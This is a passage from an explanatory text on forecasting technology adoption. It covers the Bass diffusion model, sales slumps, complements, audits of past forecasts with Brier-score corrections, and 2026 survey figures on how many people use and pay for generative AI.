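*F*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−(*p* + *q*)*t*)] / [1 + (*q*/*p*) × exp(−(*p* + *q*)*t*)].

If *q* is larger than *p*, yearly adoption rises to a peak at

*t** = ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*)

and then falls. If *p* is larger, adoption is fastest on the first day and declines from there, as it may for a film whose fans all go in the opening week.

*A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) collected 213 applications and found average values of *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. With these values, new adoptions per year peak after ln(12.67) / 0.41, or about 6.2 years.

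| Years since the start | Share of eventual adopters who have adopted | Penetration if the ceiling is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 15% | 6% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 6.2 (peak) | 46% | 18% |
| 10 | 81% | 33% |
| 15 | 97% | 39% |

Once 20 percent of eventual adopters have the product, for example, the rest adopt at a rate of 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.2, or 10.6 percent a year. Imitation already contributes more than twice as much to that rate as independent decisions. Over the product's whole life, independent decisions account for about a fifth of all adoptions.

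Estimates vary considerably around these averages, typically from 0.01 to 0.03 for *p* and from 0.3 to 0.5 for *q*. The peak comes at about 11 years with the lowest values of both, and at about 5.3 years with the highest. A forecaster without a close analogy should give a range at least that wide.

Forecasters will also probably predict the peak several years too early if they count the 6.2 years from launch. With the average values and a ceiling of 80 percent, modelled penetration passes 1.7 percent after about seven months, but Golder and Tellis found that real products took six years from launch to reach that level. The two results conflict only if both are measured from launch, and Golder and Tellis note that researchers who fit diffusion models often use data only from takeoff onwards. If the model's time starts at takeoff, the peak comes about six years later, or about twelve years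 after launch for a typical post-war product.

Calling *q* imitation is an interpretation, because sales data don't record why people bought. A falling price can produce the same S-shaped curve if a few rich households can afford the product first, then the large middle group, and finally the poor. Sood and Van den Bulte (2016), in *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?*, therefore expect a more pronounced S-shape in countries with unequal incomes when falling prices drive adoption. This may not matter much for a forecast, but a company that takes a high *q* as proof of word of mouth could spend money on the wrong campaign.

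The basic equation also leaves out replacement purchases and people who stop using what they adopted.

### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

Three years of data are not enough to find the Bass model's three unknowns, as two invented products show. The first has a ceiling of 80 percent, with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.40. The second has a ceiling of 20 percent, with *p* = 0.04 and *q* = 0.48.

| Year | Penetration with a ceiling of 80% | Penetration with a ceiling of 20% |
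|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 2.40% | 2.47% |
| 3 | 4.46% | 4.49% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 11.3% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 16.6% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 47% | 19% |

After three years, the two products differ by about three hundredths of a percentage point. A company that builds enough capacity for the first product will have four times as much as it needs if it turns out to be selling the second.

Rewriting the equation in terms of penetration shows where the information is missing. If *A* = *mF*, then

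d*A*/d*t* = *mp* + (*q* − *p*)*A* − (*q*/*m*)*A*².

At the start, *A* is close to zero, so only *mp* matters. It is 0.8 percentage points a year for both products (80 × 0.01 and 20 × 0.04), so a small group of eager buyers initially produces about the same growth as a large group of hesitant ones. The second term makes the smaller product grow slightly faster, but the last term, which slows growth as the market fills up, is stronger for that product. These two differences almost cancel out in the first three years. Because the last term contains *A*², it becomes large only when penetration is high.

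Better measurement would not have helped much. In year 4 the products differ by 0.4 percentage points, but a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. The gap grows to 1.5 points in year 5, which is still smaller than the margin. A single survey of that size would not reliably distinguish the products until year 6. By then yearly adoption of the smaller product has already peaked, at 4.8 years, while yearly adoption of the larger one peaks in year 9.

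This case is extreme because the numbers were chosen to match. Real products seldom match so closely, but recessions, price cuts and counting errors in real data can easily hide larger differences. Sood and Van den Bulte report that estimates of diffusion models are biased, and more so when the data cover fewer years. They avoid the problem in their main analysis by measuring the time between two observed levels of penetration, which doesn't require a ceiling.

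A forecaster who needs a ceiling has to take it from other evidence, such as attribute scores or the penetration of several earlier products, and then fit *p* and *q* to the sales data. It is safer to fit them for a low, a middle and a high ceiling and publish all three curves. Often the curves will be close together for the next two years but far apart over the next ten, and the forecaster should report this when it happens.

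### When sales fall after an early peak

After takeoff, sales often go through a slump that Chandrasekaran and Tellis call a saddle, which neither takeoff models nor smooth Bass curves predict. They counted a slump when sales fell for at least two years in a row to at least 10 percent below their first peak. Of the 156 product-country pairs in which sales had taken off, 148 had a saddle. Sales later passed the old peak in 120 of those 148.

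| | Electronics | Kitchen and laundry appliances |
|---|---|---|
| Years from takeoff to the start of the slump | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Penetration at the start | 26% | 33% |
| Fall in sales in the first year | 17% | 10% |
| Years until sales passed the old peak | 6.6 | 8.5 |

The last row covers only cases in which sales had recovered by the end of the data. In the other 28, sales had not yet recovered or never did, so the true average wait is longer. DVD player sales had recovered in just one of the ten countries where they had slumped. Chandrasekaran and Tellis estimate that about 11 percent of slumps in electronics sales are permanent, and almost none of those in appliance sales are. Video recorder sales in Portugal and Spain never returned to their peak.

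Sales can fall while ownership keeps growing. Penetration averaged 31 percent when the slumps began and 41 percent when sales recovered. Sales of a product could therefore drop by a third in the same year that more households own it than ever. A manufacturer may close a factory if it mistakes the slump for the end, and then be unable to meet demand when it returns, or may be left with unsold stock if it ignores the slump.

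Chandrasekaran and Tellis tested three explanations for these slumps. The first, associated with the business writer Geoffrey Moore, is a "chasm" between enthusiasts, who buy a device because it is new, and ordinary buyers, who don't trust the enthusiasts' advice. Sales to enthusiasts run out before ordinary buyers start buying. The second is recession. West German dishwasher sales, for example, peaked in 1973 and fell when the economy contracted in 1974. The third is that people may put off buying because they expect a better version soon.

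Recessions made a slump more likely for appliances but had no clear effect on electronics. A burst of important patents, used as a sign of technical change, was linked to slumps in both. For electronics, a slump was also more likely when penetration was near the level at which slumps had begun in other countries, which Chandrasekaran and Tellis count as support for the chasm. This evidence seems thinner than the evidence for recessions, because anything else that tends to happen at a certain penetration, such as sellers running out of households that can afford the current price, would produce the same result.

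The patent measure is also ambiguous, because more patents in electronics predicted both the start of a slump and the recovery from it. People may well wait for a better model and then buy it when it arrives, but a forecaster who sees patents rise can't tell whether a slump or a recovery is coming. In a test on four recent products, the model's predictions of when a slump would start were off by 2.4 years on average. That is accurate enough to justify planning for some spare cash, but hardly enough to choose the year in which to cut production.

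### Waiting for complements

Averages also don't explain why inkjet printers quickly replaced dot-matrix printers while high-definition television took decades. Golder and Tellis suggested that complements might account for some of the differences in time to takeoff, but didn't include them in their model.

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) explain the pace of substitution mainly through complements. They distinguish how well a technology performs as its maker developed it from how well it performs in use. An electric car may have an excellent battery, but its owner also needs somewhere to charge it. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Kapoor compared the problem to a superb camera for which only poor film is on sale. The film limits the quality of the photographs, so buyers have little reason to pay for the camera.

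Meanwhile, the old technology may keep improving. Better engines and fuels have let petrol cars go further on each gallon, which raises the standard an electric car has to beat. Adner and Kapoor therefore expect replacement to be fastest when the new technology's complements need little further work and the old technology has little room to improve. They expect it to be slowest when the complements need a lot of work and the old technology can still improve a lot.

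They tested this on machines for lithography, the process that prints circuits on computer chips. The machine shines light or another form of energy through a mask, which carries the circuit pattern, onto a silicon wafer coated with a sensitive chemical called a resist. The mask and the resist are the complements. Between 1972 and 2009, manufacturers introduced ten new generations of machine. At launch, each could print finer circuits than the market leader, and the chip makers were well informed and wanted finer circuits. Yet according to Tuck School of Business' *In with the New?*, some generations took two years to dominate the market, while others took as long as eleven or never did.

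| Complements for the new machine | Room to improve the old machine | New generations | Years until the new machine outsold the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ready | Little | 4 | 3 on average |
| Mostly ready | A lot | 1 | 7 |
| Not ready | Little | 2 | Never |
| Not ready | A lot | 3 | More than 11 on average; one never |

One of the slow cases shows how the two causes can combine. The finest detail a machine can print is

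resolution = *k*₁ × *λ* / NA,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, NA depends on the lens and the design of the machine, and *k*₁ depends largely on the mask and the resist. A smaller result is better. In 1988 a new generation reduced the wavelength from 365 to 248 nanometres. With everything else equal, that makes the smallest detail about 32 percent smaller. But existing resists didn't work properly with the new light, and chemists needed years to develop one that did. The number of conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales took off as it declined.

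During the wait, engineers found a new kind of mask that lowered *k*₁ for the old machines. It helped cut their limit by 30 percent, from 500 to 350 nanometres. Chip makers could therefore gain nearly as much by improving the old machines as they had expected from the shorter wavelength alone. The new machine took eleven years to outsell the old one.

The account fits all ten cases reasonably well, but ten cases divided among four groups is a small test, and one group contains a single case. Adner and Kapoor also expected that when complements are missing and the old machine can't improve, replacement will be slow at first and then very fast. That prediction remained untested because a third technology that could use existing masks and resists overtook both generations in that group before either had a fast phase.

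Hindsight is a more serious problem for forecasters. Adner and Kapoor measured the old machine's room to improve by how much it later did improve. They judged how ready the complements were by counting trade-journal articles about problems with them, including articles published up to five years after launch. A forecaster in the launch year would have had neither number. Industry experts agreed with the classifications when interviewed, but they also knew the outcomes.

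For consumer products, the argument explains some delays better than others. Kapoor points out that hybrid cars gained market share much faster than electric cars because hybrid owners could keep using ordinary filling stations. The Picturephone's uptake depended on other people subscribing. The microwave oven needed only an ordinary socket and ordinary food, but high prices and the radiation scare still held it back. A forecaster who checks only the complements will miss obstacles like these.

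Forecasters can list everything a product needs and estimate separately when each thing will be ready. Suppose a new device needs three complements, and each has a 70 percent chance of being ready within five years. If the three are independent, the chance that all are ready by then is 0.7³, or about 34 percent. People who judge each complement "likely" to be ready can easily overlook that all three together are unlikely to be. Complements are often not fully independent, because a company that believes in the device may pay for several at once, which raises the chance that all will be ready.

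### Is adoption speeding up?

Many forecasters assume that new products now spread much faster than old ones did. The World Economic Forum's *A brief history of technology* makes the usual case. The telephone dates from 1876, but landlines didn't reach 80 percent of American households until the 1960s. Tablet computers spread from almost no one to half the population in about five years.

This comparison counts the telephone's years from its invention, but the tablet's from the point where sales were about to grow. Tablet computers had been on sale for years before Apple's iPad made them popular in 2010. The histories of the video recorder and the smartphone show the effect of the starting date. Roughly two-thirds of American households had a video recorder by 1990. About two-thirds of American adults had a smartphone by early 2015, if ownership rose steadily between Pew's 2013 and 2016 surveys.

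| Product and starting date | Years until about two-thirds had one |
|---|---|
| Video recorder, from the first broadcast model (1956) | 34 |
| Video recorder, from the first home model (1965) | 25 |
| Video recorder, from Betamax in the United States (1975) | 15 |
| Smartphone, from IBM's Simon (1994) | 21 |
| Smartphone, from the first pocket computers that made calls (2002) | 13 |
| Smartphone, from the iPhone (2007) | 8 |

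Measuring from different starting points can exaggerate how much adoption has accelerated, giving 34 years for video recorders and 8 for smartphones. If both are counted from the first model an ordinary person could buy, the figures are 25 years for video recorders and 21 for smartphones. If both are counted from the model that made the product popular, they are 15 and 8. Smartphones spread faster in each case, but the size of the difference depends mostly on the starting point. The populations also differ, since a household needs only one video recorder and most adults want their own phone.

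Researchers have the same trouble with launch dates. Sood and Van den Bulte mention three earlier studies whose dates for the microwave oven's US launch differ by up to eleven years. Other studies take the first year with sales data as the launch year. This makes diffusion look faster than it was, because statisticians often begin counting a product only after it has become fairly common.

To avoid this, Sood and Van den Bulte started the clock when a product reached 1 percent of a country's households and measured how long it took to reach 10 and 50 percent. Their 848 histories covered 15 products in 86 countries between 1977 and 2010. They conclude that diffusion did accelerate, more clearly for the time to 50 percent than for the time to 10 percent. The time to 50 percent shortened more in rich countries than in poor ones, so the gap between them widened. In India, none of the products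 went from 1 to 50 percent during the period.

Their evidence for acceleration is weaker than that summary suggests. A product is more likely to cross the 10 percent line in its fifth year than in its first, because adoption follows an S-shaped curve. If a data set contains more products near their fifth year in 2005 than in 1985, more of them will cross the line in 2005 even if nothing has sped up. In the basic models for reaching 10 percent, the apparent acceleration disappeared once Sood and Van den Bulte accounted for each product's age. The calendar year is the starting year plus the product's age, so no such model can fully separate the effects of all three.

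Earlier studies disagree too. Sood and Van den Bulte cite several that found acceleration within the United States and others that found little or none. One of the more careful studies, by Hartman, Mallick and Talukdar, followed 4 products in 31 countries without treating the first year of data as the launch year, and found no uniform acceleration. Recent products also have shorter records, and if a model sets their ceilings too low, their uptake will seem to approach those ceilings faster than it really does.

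There is better evidence that products start to spread sooner than they used to. Golder and Tellis found that products introduced before the Second World War took an average of 18 years from launch to takeoff, while those introduced after it took six. *Global Takeoff of New Products* also reports that the time to takeoff is shortening and becoming more similar across countries. Sood and Van den Bulte describe a study by Comin and Hobijn of two centuries of industrial technologies, which found that newer technologies reached each country with less delay. That trend was about as strong before 1950 as after, so the internet can't be the main cause.

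Existing infrastructure probably explains a good part of the change, as the World Economic Forum also suggests. A telephone company had to run a wire to each home, and an electric washing machine was useless in a house without electricity. The tablet's first buyers already had power sockets and, in many cases, home internet connections, so the slow work of installing them had been done earlier for other products. Smartphones fell in between. They used existing mobile networks, but AT&T still had to spend billions of dollars on its network.

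DeGusta's finding that television spread as fast in the early 1950s as smartphones did later fits this explanation. Television also arrived in homes that already had electricity, and one transmitter could reach thousands of them without a cable to each. If the general pace of adoption had been rising steadily for sixty years, smartphones should have spread much faster than television.

For a product that works with what people already have, six years to takeoff is a better starting point than eighteen, and a somewhat shorter time may be reasonable. The estimate should not be shortened for products that require charging stations, new wiring or a trained repair trade, because their makers still have to wait for these to be in place. Comparisons of generative AI with the personal computer and the internet should account for the fact that most of its first users already had both.

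## Correcting a forecast for the record of forecasts like it

Every estimate of a ceiling or a takeoff date depends on assumptions about prices, rivals and complements that nobody can check at launch. But a forecaster can check how often similar past forecasts came true and adjust the new one accordingly. Researchers have graded well over a thousand old predictions about technology. The share they found correct ranges from about one in eight to three in four, mainly because they graded different kinds of claims by different rules.

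### Growth markets that didn't grow

Between 1984 and 1986 Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor at the City University of New York, and Conrad Berenson reviewed forecasts of growing technology markets from the previous 20 years. Fewer than one in four had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?* Schnaars expanded on this work in his book *Megamistakes*. One review of the book, The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*, puts the accurate share at about 20 percent. Another, *Back to the future again*, says less than a quarter of the predicted growth markets appeared.

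Schnaars drew on corporate studies, magazines such as Newsweek and Business Week, and books by professional futurists. Many of the forecasts included dates and dollar figures. A 1972 forecast, for example, put Goodyear's moving-pavement business at $6 billion in the 1980s. Video recorders, microwave ovens and express mail were among the few successes.

Berenson and Schnaars thought forecasters had paid too much attention to the technology and too little to its market. The Christian Science Monitor lists the questions Schnaars wanted forecasters to ask: who the customers are, how many there are, what they would gain over what they already use, and whether they would have to change old habits. Schnaars considered these questions common sense. They are close to Rogers's attributes.

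The review gives the 20 percent figure but not the rule for deciding whether a forecast was right. If someone predicts a market of $1 billion by 1985 and it reaches $600 million that year and $1 billion in 1990, a strict judge will call the forecast wrong, but a lenient one may not. The figure also covers only markets that someone expected to boom. Magazines rarely report forecasts of modest growth, which may well have been more accurate.

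Schnaars found a much better record for short forecasts. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey*, which he co-wrote, found that 80 percent of the magazine's outlooks correctly predicted an industry's general direction for the coming year. The magazine's specific forecasts also beat a naive method on average in all five industries examined. Predicting the direction of an established industry for one year is far easier than predicting the size of a new market in ten, so neither percentage can be used for the other kind of forecast.

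### Later audits and their grading rules

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and specialists in a field did no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Molnar made both kinds for AT&T in 1969, when he predicted video calls and hoped they might stop city traffic from growing.

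Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, tested a famous 1967 list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute considered very likely by the year 2000. Eight judges rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one). About 45 percent had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

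This rule was so strict that one judge could make a forecast fail. A rating of 2 meant that the innovation had arrived, and a 3 meant that it had not arrived yet. If seven judges gave a 2 and the eighth gave a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed.

Kahn and Wiener were far more than 45 percent confident in their forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers their confidence from a second list of 25 innovations they thought less likely. They described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means chances between one in six and five in six. Since they thought the main 100 likelier, they must have given each a chance above five in six, or 83 percent. Muehlhauser concedes that they may have meant something weaker, and that it is hard to judge how difficult the list was without forecasts by other experts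 of the time. Even so, a reader in 1967 should have taken Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" to mean slightly less than an even chance.

Schnaars also used *The Year 2000*, the book containing the list, as a source, so his result and Albright's are not fully independent. Schnaars graded the book more than ten years before its deadline.

The largest audit was for the US Department of Defense. The Tauri Group, a consultancy, found 2,279 forecasts in 300 documents and checked 1,055 against later evidence, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods the group compared did better than random guessing. But the group could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, and it could grade only forecasts specific enough to check.

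Carie Mullins, who prepared that audit, also worked on a related study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). It counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length before or after the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 was correct if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this standard, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them larger errors. It allowed an error of six years on a 20-year forecast but only about seven months on a two-year one.

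Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend in prices, were best at predicting when. A forecaster can combine the two by asking engineers what is feasible and using price and sales data to estimate the date.

Kott and Perconti reported much better results for 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists and engineers graded them from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. A prediction counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, the system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. That rule makes sense for weapons, which armies may not deploy until there is a war, but it would be far too generous for consumer products. A 1960 prediction that a videophone would be on sale by 1970 would have scored 1,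 although the Picturephone never had more than 453 customers.

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, used almost the opposite rule. He looked at 40 technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* picked between 2001 and 2005 because it expected them to "soon have a profound impact on the economy". Seven were too vague to match with sales data. Of the other 33, only four had markets above $10 billion, mostly measured in 2015. The market for natural language processing was between $1 billion and $5 billion. That field later produced ChatGPT, so a new audit would probably rate that pick higher.

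| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or in the process | Less than half |
| Schnaars, as reviewed | Growth markets, mainly from the 1960s to the 1980s | The predicted market appeared | 20 to 25% |
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
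| Funk | 33 picks by *Technology Review* | Market above $10 billion | 12% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in experimental use anywhere | 76% |

Anyone who takes a percentage from this table should check that its rule matches the new claim. A prediction that a device will exist fits the last row, while one that it will have a huge market is closer to Schnaars's and Funk's cases. The table gives no separate success rate for forecasts of penetration. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues checked whether technologies had reached the forecast rate of adoption. Kott and Perconti also mention the TechCast project, which predicts when technologies will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialised countries. TechCast reported average errors of three years in one direction and one year in the other for forecasts ten years ahead, but it assessed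 its own forecasts and apparently relied on experts to judge when a technology had reached 30 percent.

### The computing exception

Schnaars found one industry, computers, where bold forecasts regularly came true. In 1962 John Mauchly, who had helped build one of the first electronic computers, predicted that businessmen would carry computers in their pockets by the 1980s. Schnaars counts this as amazingly accurate because portable and laptop computers were in wide use when he wrote. That is generous, since 1980s laptops were too big for a pocket, but a forecast that bold would have been much less accurate in most other industries.

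Other audits support the exception. Albright's judges rated about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communication as correct, and no more than half in any other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protective equipment. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but could not tell why from their data.

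Schnaars thought that how steadily an industry changed mattered more than how fast. Computers became cheaper and better year after year, so even a reckless extrapolation had a fair chance of being right. Albright suggests much the same and adds that the trends were already visible in 1967. In other fields, a steady past was a poor guide. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) argues that someone in 1966 who extended the historical pace of change in transport, materials or medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics.

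Computing forecasts have done best when they concerned the technology's general cost, power or spread, so the exception doesn't cover every computing product. Forecasters were wrong about the computerphone, and the research firm IDC had to cut its sales forecasts for Intel's Itanium processor over four years, as Influencer Relations recounts. Demand for a particular machine depends on its rivals and its price, much as demand for a moving pavement does.

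### Wrong, or only early?

The other main reply to Schnaars is that several of the technologies he counts as failures, including picture phones and videotex, later arrived in another form. On this view, forecasters were right about what people would do but wrong about when.

Some failed forecasts are easier than others to defend as merely early. The prediction that people would hibernate, for example, has still not come true. *The future is not what it used to be* noted in 1998 that nobody had built colonies under the sea, and that automated grocery shops were feasible but unwanted. Many supermarkets have since installed self-checkout machines. Whether that fulfils the old prediction depends on how much of the shop has to be automatic, and someone who can decide this afterwards can count almost any forecast as correct.

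Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to give a date too late as one too early, which seems to contradict the idea that forecasters usually expect things too soon. But nobody can know a forecast's final timing error until the event happens, so a count limited to completed events would leave out the predictions that haven't yet come true, which are the most over-optimistic.

The "hype cycle", a popular model from the technology research company Gartner, describes how delayed technologies recover. Expectations rise to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb to a plateau as the technology becomes useful. If products reliably followed this path, disappointment would be a sign of later success.

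Most emerging technologies don't seem to follow Gartner's hype cycle, in which inflated expectations give way to a trough of disappointment and then a recovery. The investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 to 2016, which covered more than 200 technologies. Over 50 appeared in only one year, and just a handful moved through the stages roughly as the model describes. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Most of the sales slumps that Chandrasekaran and Tellis studied did end in recovery, but those products had already taken off. There is much less evidence of demand for a technology that disappoints before takeoff.

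### Forecasts that were too low

Some forecasts are too low, and cutting every forecast, as someone who has read only Schnaars will want to do, can make those worse. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra compared solar power projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, with what happened. According to strategy+business' *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks?*, the projections looked like steady lines and lagged far behind actual growth for 15 years in a row. As manufacturers made more panels, panels became cheaper. Banks also learned to finance them and governments supported them, and each of these changes encouraged the others.

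The IEA describes its projections as scenarios that show what would follow from certain policies, not as forecasts. That would explain some of the shortfall if governments kept adding support. This defence is less convincing after 15 years, because by then the scenarios had visibly erred in the same direction each time. However, each edition covers many of the same years as the one before, so the 15 editions are not independent tests.

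A better-known example has weaker evidence. In the usual version, AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones would be in use in 2000, and McKinsey answered about 900,000. The United States alone had more than 100 million by then. But the original report doesn't seem to be public, and retellings differ on whether the figure was for the United States or the world. Without the report, nobody can check what price or type of phone the forecast was based on. The story may be true, but it shouldn't be counted among graded forecasts.

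Audits can also miss pessimism when forecasters leave a technology out instead of making a forecast that can be graded. Funk lists eight technologies that grew to more than $10 billion without ever making *Technology Review*'s list, including smartphones at $400 billion and tablet computers at $60 billion. He collected them with hindsight from the business press, so they can't be used to estimate how often the list missed successful technologies. They do show that a list can overestimate the technologies it includes while underestimating ones it omits. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their study doesn't count the technologies that forecasters failed to predict.

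### Four steps for correcting a forecast

A reader correcting a forecast can first ask who gains if people believe it. Display Daily, a trade publication, points out that market forecasts are sold to companies in that market, and that few would pay to read that their technology will never succeed. Start-ups also use high forecasts to attract investors. *strategy+business* claims the opposite, that optimists suffer more for being wrong than cautious people do. Both may be right about different forecasters. An analyst who sells reports to start-ups has reason to forecast high, while an official whose errors make headlines may prefer to forecast low. Ballmer, whose company made rival phone software, had an interest in a low forecast for the iPhone.

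The next step is to find the source's earlier forecasts, which show the direction and size of its errors better than guesses about its motives do. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) describes this check for a railway it calls the A-Train. The forecaster gave investors no evidence that its past forecasts had been accurate, and the few that outsiders could check were extremely poor. A source that won't share its record should get no more trust than the average source of its kind.

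Past revisions can help correct a forecast even before the outcome is known. A forecaster who uses new information well should revise upwards about as often as downwards. IDC cut its Itanium forecast repeatedly, so a reader could have expected the next revision to be another cut.

The next step is to widen the range. Fye and colleagues' results suggest that a window of 30 percent on either side of the predicted date has about a 40 percent chance of containing the actual date for forecasts up to ten years ahead, and about a 14 percent chance for longer ones. A range meant to contain the actual date 80 percent of the time therefore has to be much wider.

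Finally, a forecaster should postpone a prediction before dropping it. A missed deadline is evidence against a forecast, but some products arrive twenty years late. To avoid postponing a failed prediction indefinitely, she should set the new date in advance, along with a limit after which she will count the prediction as wrong.

### Correcting the 1968 fax forecast

In 1968, an executive predicted that fax sales would climb to 500,000 within a few years, and the outcome is now known. A precise version of the prediction might be "In at least one calendar year up to the end of 1973, manufacturers will sell 500,000 fax machines." Businesses were using roughly 4,000 machines in 1968. Even if all of them had been sold that year, annual sales would have had to grow 125-fold in five years, or 2.6-fold every year, to reach 500,000.

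The forecast came from an industry trying to win customers, so it was probably too high. Schnaars's account doesn't include the executive's name or earlier forecasts, so the best available substitute is the record of growth-market forecasts. About 20 percent of those came true, which suggests a 20 percent chance for this one by 1973. No audit gives the chances for later dates, but a reasonable guess might be 45 percent by 1983 and 70 percent by 1993, with the other 30 percent for later or never.

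The Brier score measures the accuracy of such probabilities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

| Deadline | Corrected chance | Sales had reached 500,000? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 1983 | 45% | No | 0.20 |
| 1993 | 70% | Almost certainly | 0.09 |

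If the executive was 90 percent sure of his date, his score for 1973 was 0.81. Someone who gave up on fax machines in 1973 and put the chance for 1993 at 5 percent would have scored a worse 0.90. Shifting the date scored far better than either, although the guess for 1983 was only slightly better than a coin toss, which would score 0.25.

This example shows how the arithmetic works but doesn't test the method, because Schnaars published his percentages two decades after the forecast and counted that forecast among the failures. A fair test would correct a batch of current forecasts and score them when their deadlines pass.

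### When the reference class is wrong

The accuracy of the correction depends on which earlier forecasts it is based on. "Pervasive business use of computers" was on Kahn and Wiener's list. Someone in 1967 who applied Schnaars's 20 percent to it would have scored 0.64, while the 80 percent for computers and communication would have scored a better 0.04. For the Picturephone in 1969, the 20 percent would have scored better. The Picturephone was a communications device, so the 80 percent seems to apply, but it was also a new and expensive product whose seller expected a boom.

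Correcting a solar power forecast can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose an agency forecasts 50 gigawatts of new panels a year and the outcome is 100. A reader who halves the forecast because technology forecasts are usually too high will expect 25, and will be off by 75 instead of 50. A reader who knew that the agency's past solar forecasts had been too low would have raised the figure. That correction could also be wrong if the agency has since fixed its model.

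When two reference classes both seem to fit, the forecaster can calculate the answer for each and weight them. If *w* is the weight on the class with an 80 percent success rate and the other class has a rate of 20 percent, the combined chance is

0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*).

Equal weights give 50 percent. Because the classes differ so widely, the forecaster should publish both figures beside the average so that readers who prefer other weights can recalculate it.

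## Measuring how fast generative AI is being adopted

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content on request. One example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. In 2026, more than 60 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI by one estimate, and about 2 percent of American households paid for it by another. These figures could both be right, because someone who uses a free chatbot once a month is a user but not a customer. A forecaster therefore has to choose a measure of adoption before looking for similar cases.

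### The latest figures

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming track any use of generative AI in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, which draws on the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, covers people with jobs.

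*Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) brings together figures on payment for AI from two American banks, PNC and Bank of America. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) presents the Census Bureau's survey of firms alongside the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives. OpenAI gave its latest counts at a press briefing on 2 December, according to *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (Mediasat, 2026).

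| Measure | Population | Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads AI summaries in search results | US adults | February 2026 | 60% | Pew Research Center |
| Uses generative AI at all | US adults aged 18–64 | May 2026 | 61.8% | Bick and colleagues |
| Uses chatbots at all | US adults | February 2026 | 49% | Pew Research Center |
| Uses generative AI for work | Employed US adults aged 18–64 | May 2026 | 45.2% | Bick and colleagues |
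| Uses ChatGPT weekly | World | December 2026 | Over 1.2 billion people | Mediasat |
| Uses chatbots daily | US adults | February 2026 | 24% | Pew Research Center |
| Uses generative AI for work daily | US workers | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| Pays for ChatGPT | World, including business accounts | December 2026 | Over 100 million | Mediasat |
| Pays for a generative AI subscription | US households, from bank data | By August 2026 | About 2 to 3% | Illingworth |
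| Firm uses AI | US firms | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| Works at a firm that uses AI | US labour force | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* follows several of these surveys. Its November 2026 update still listed the May result as the newest for any use.

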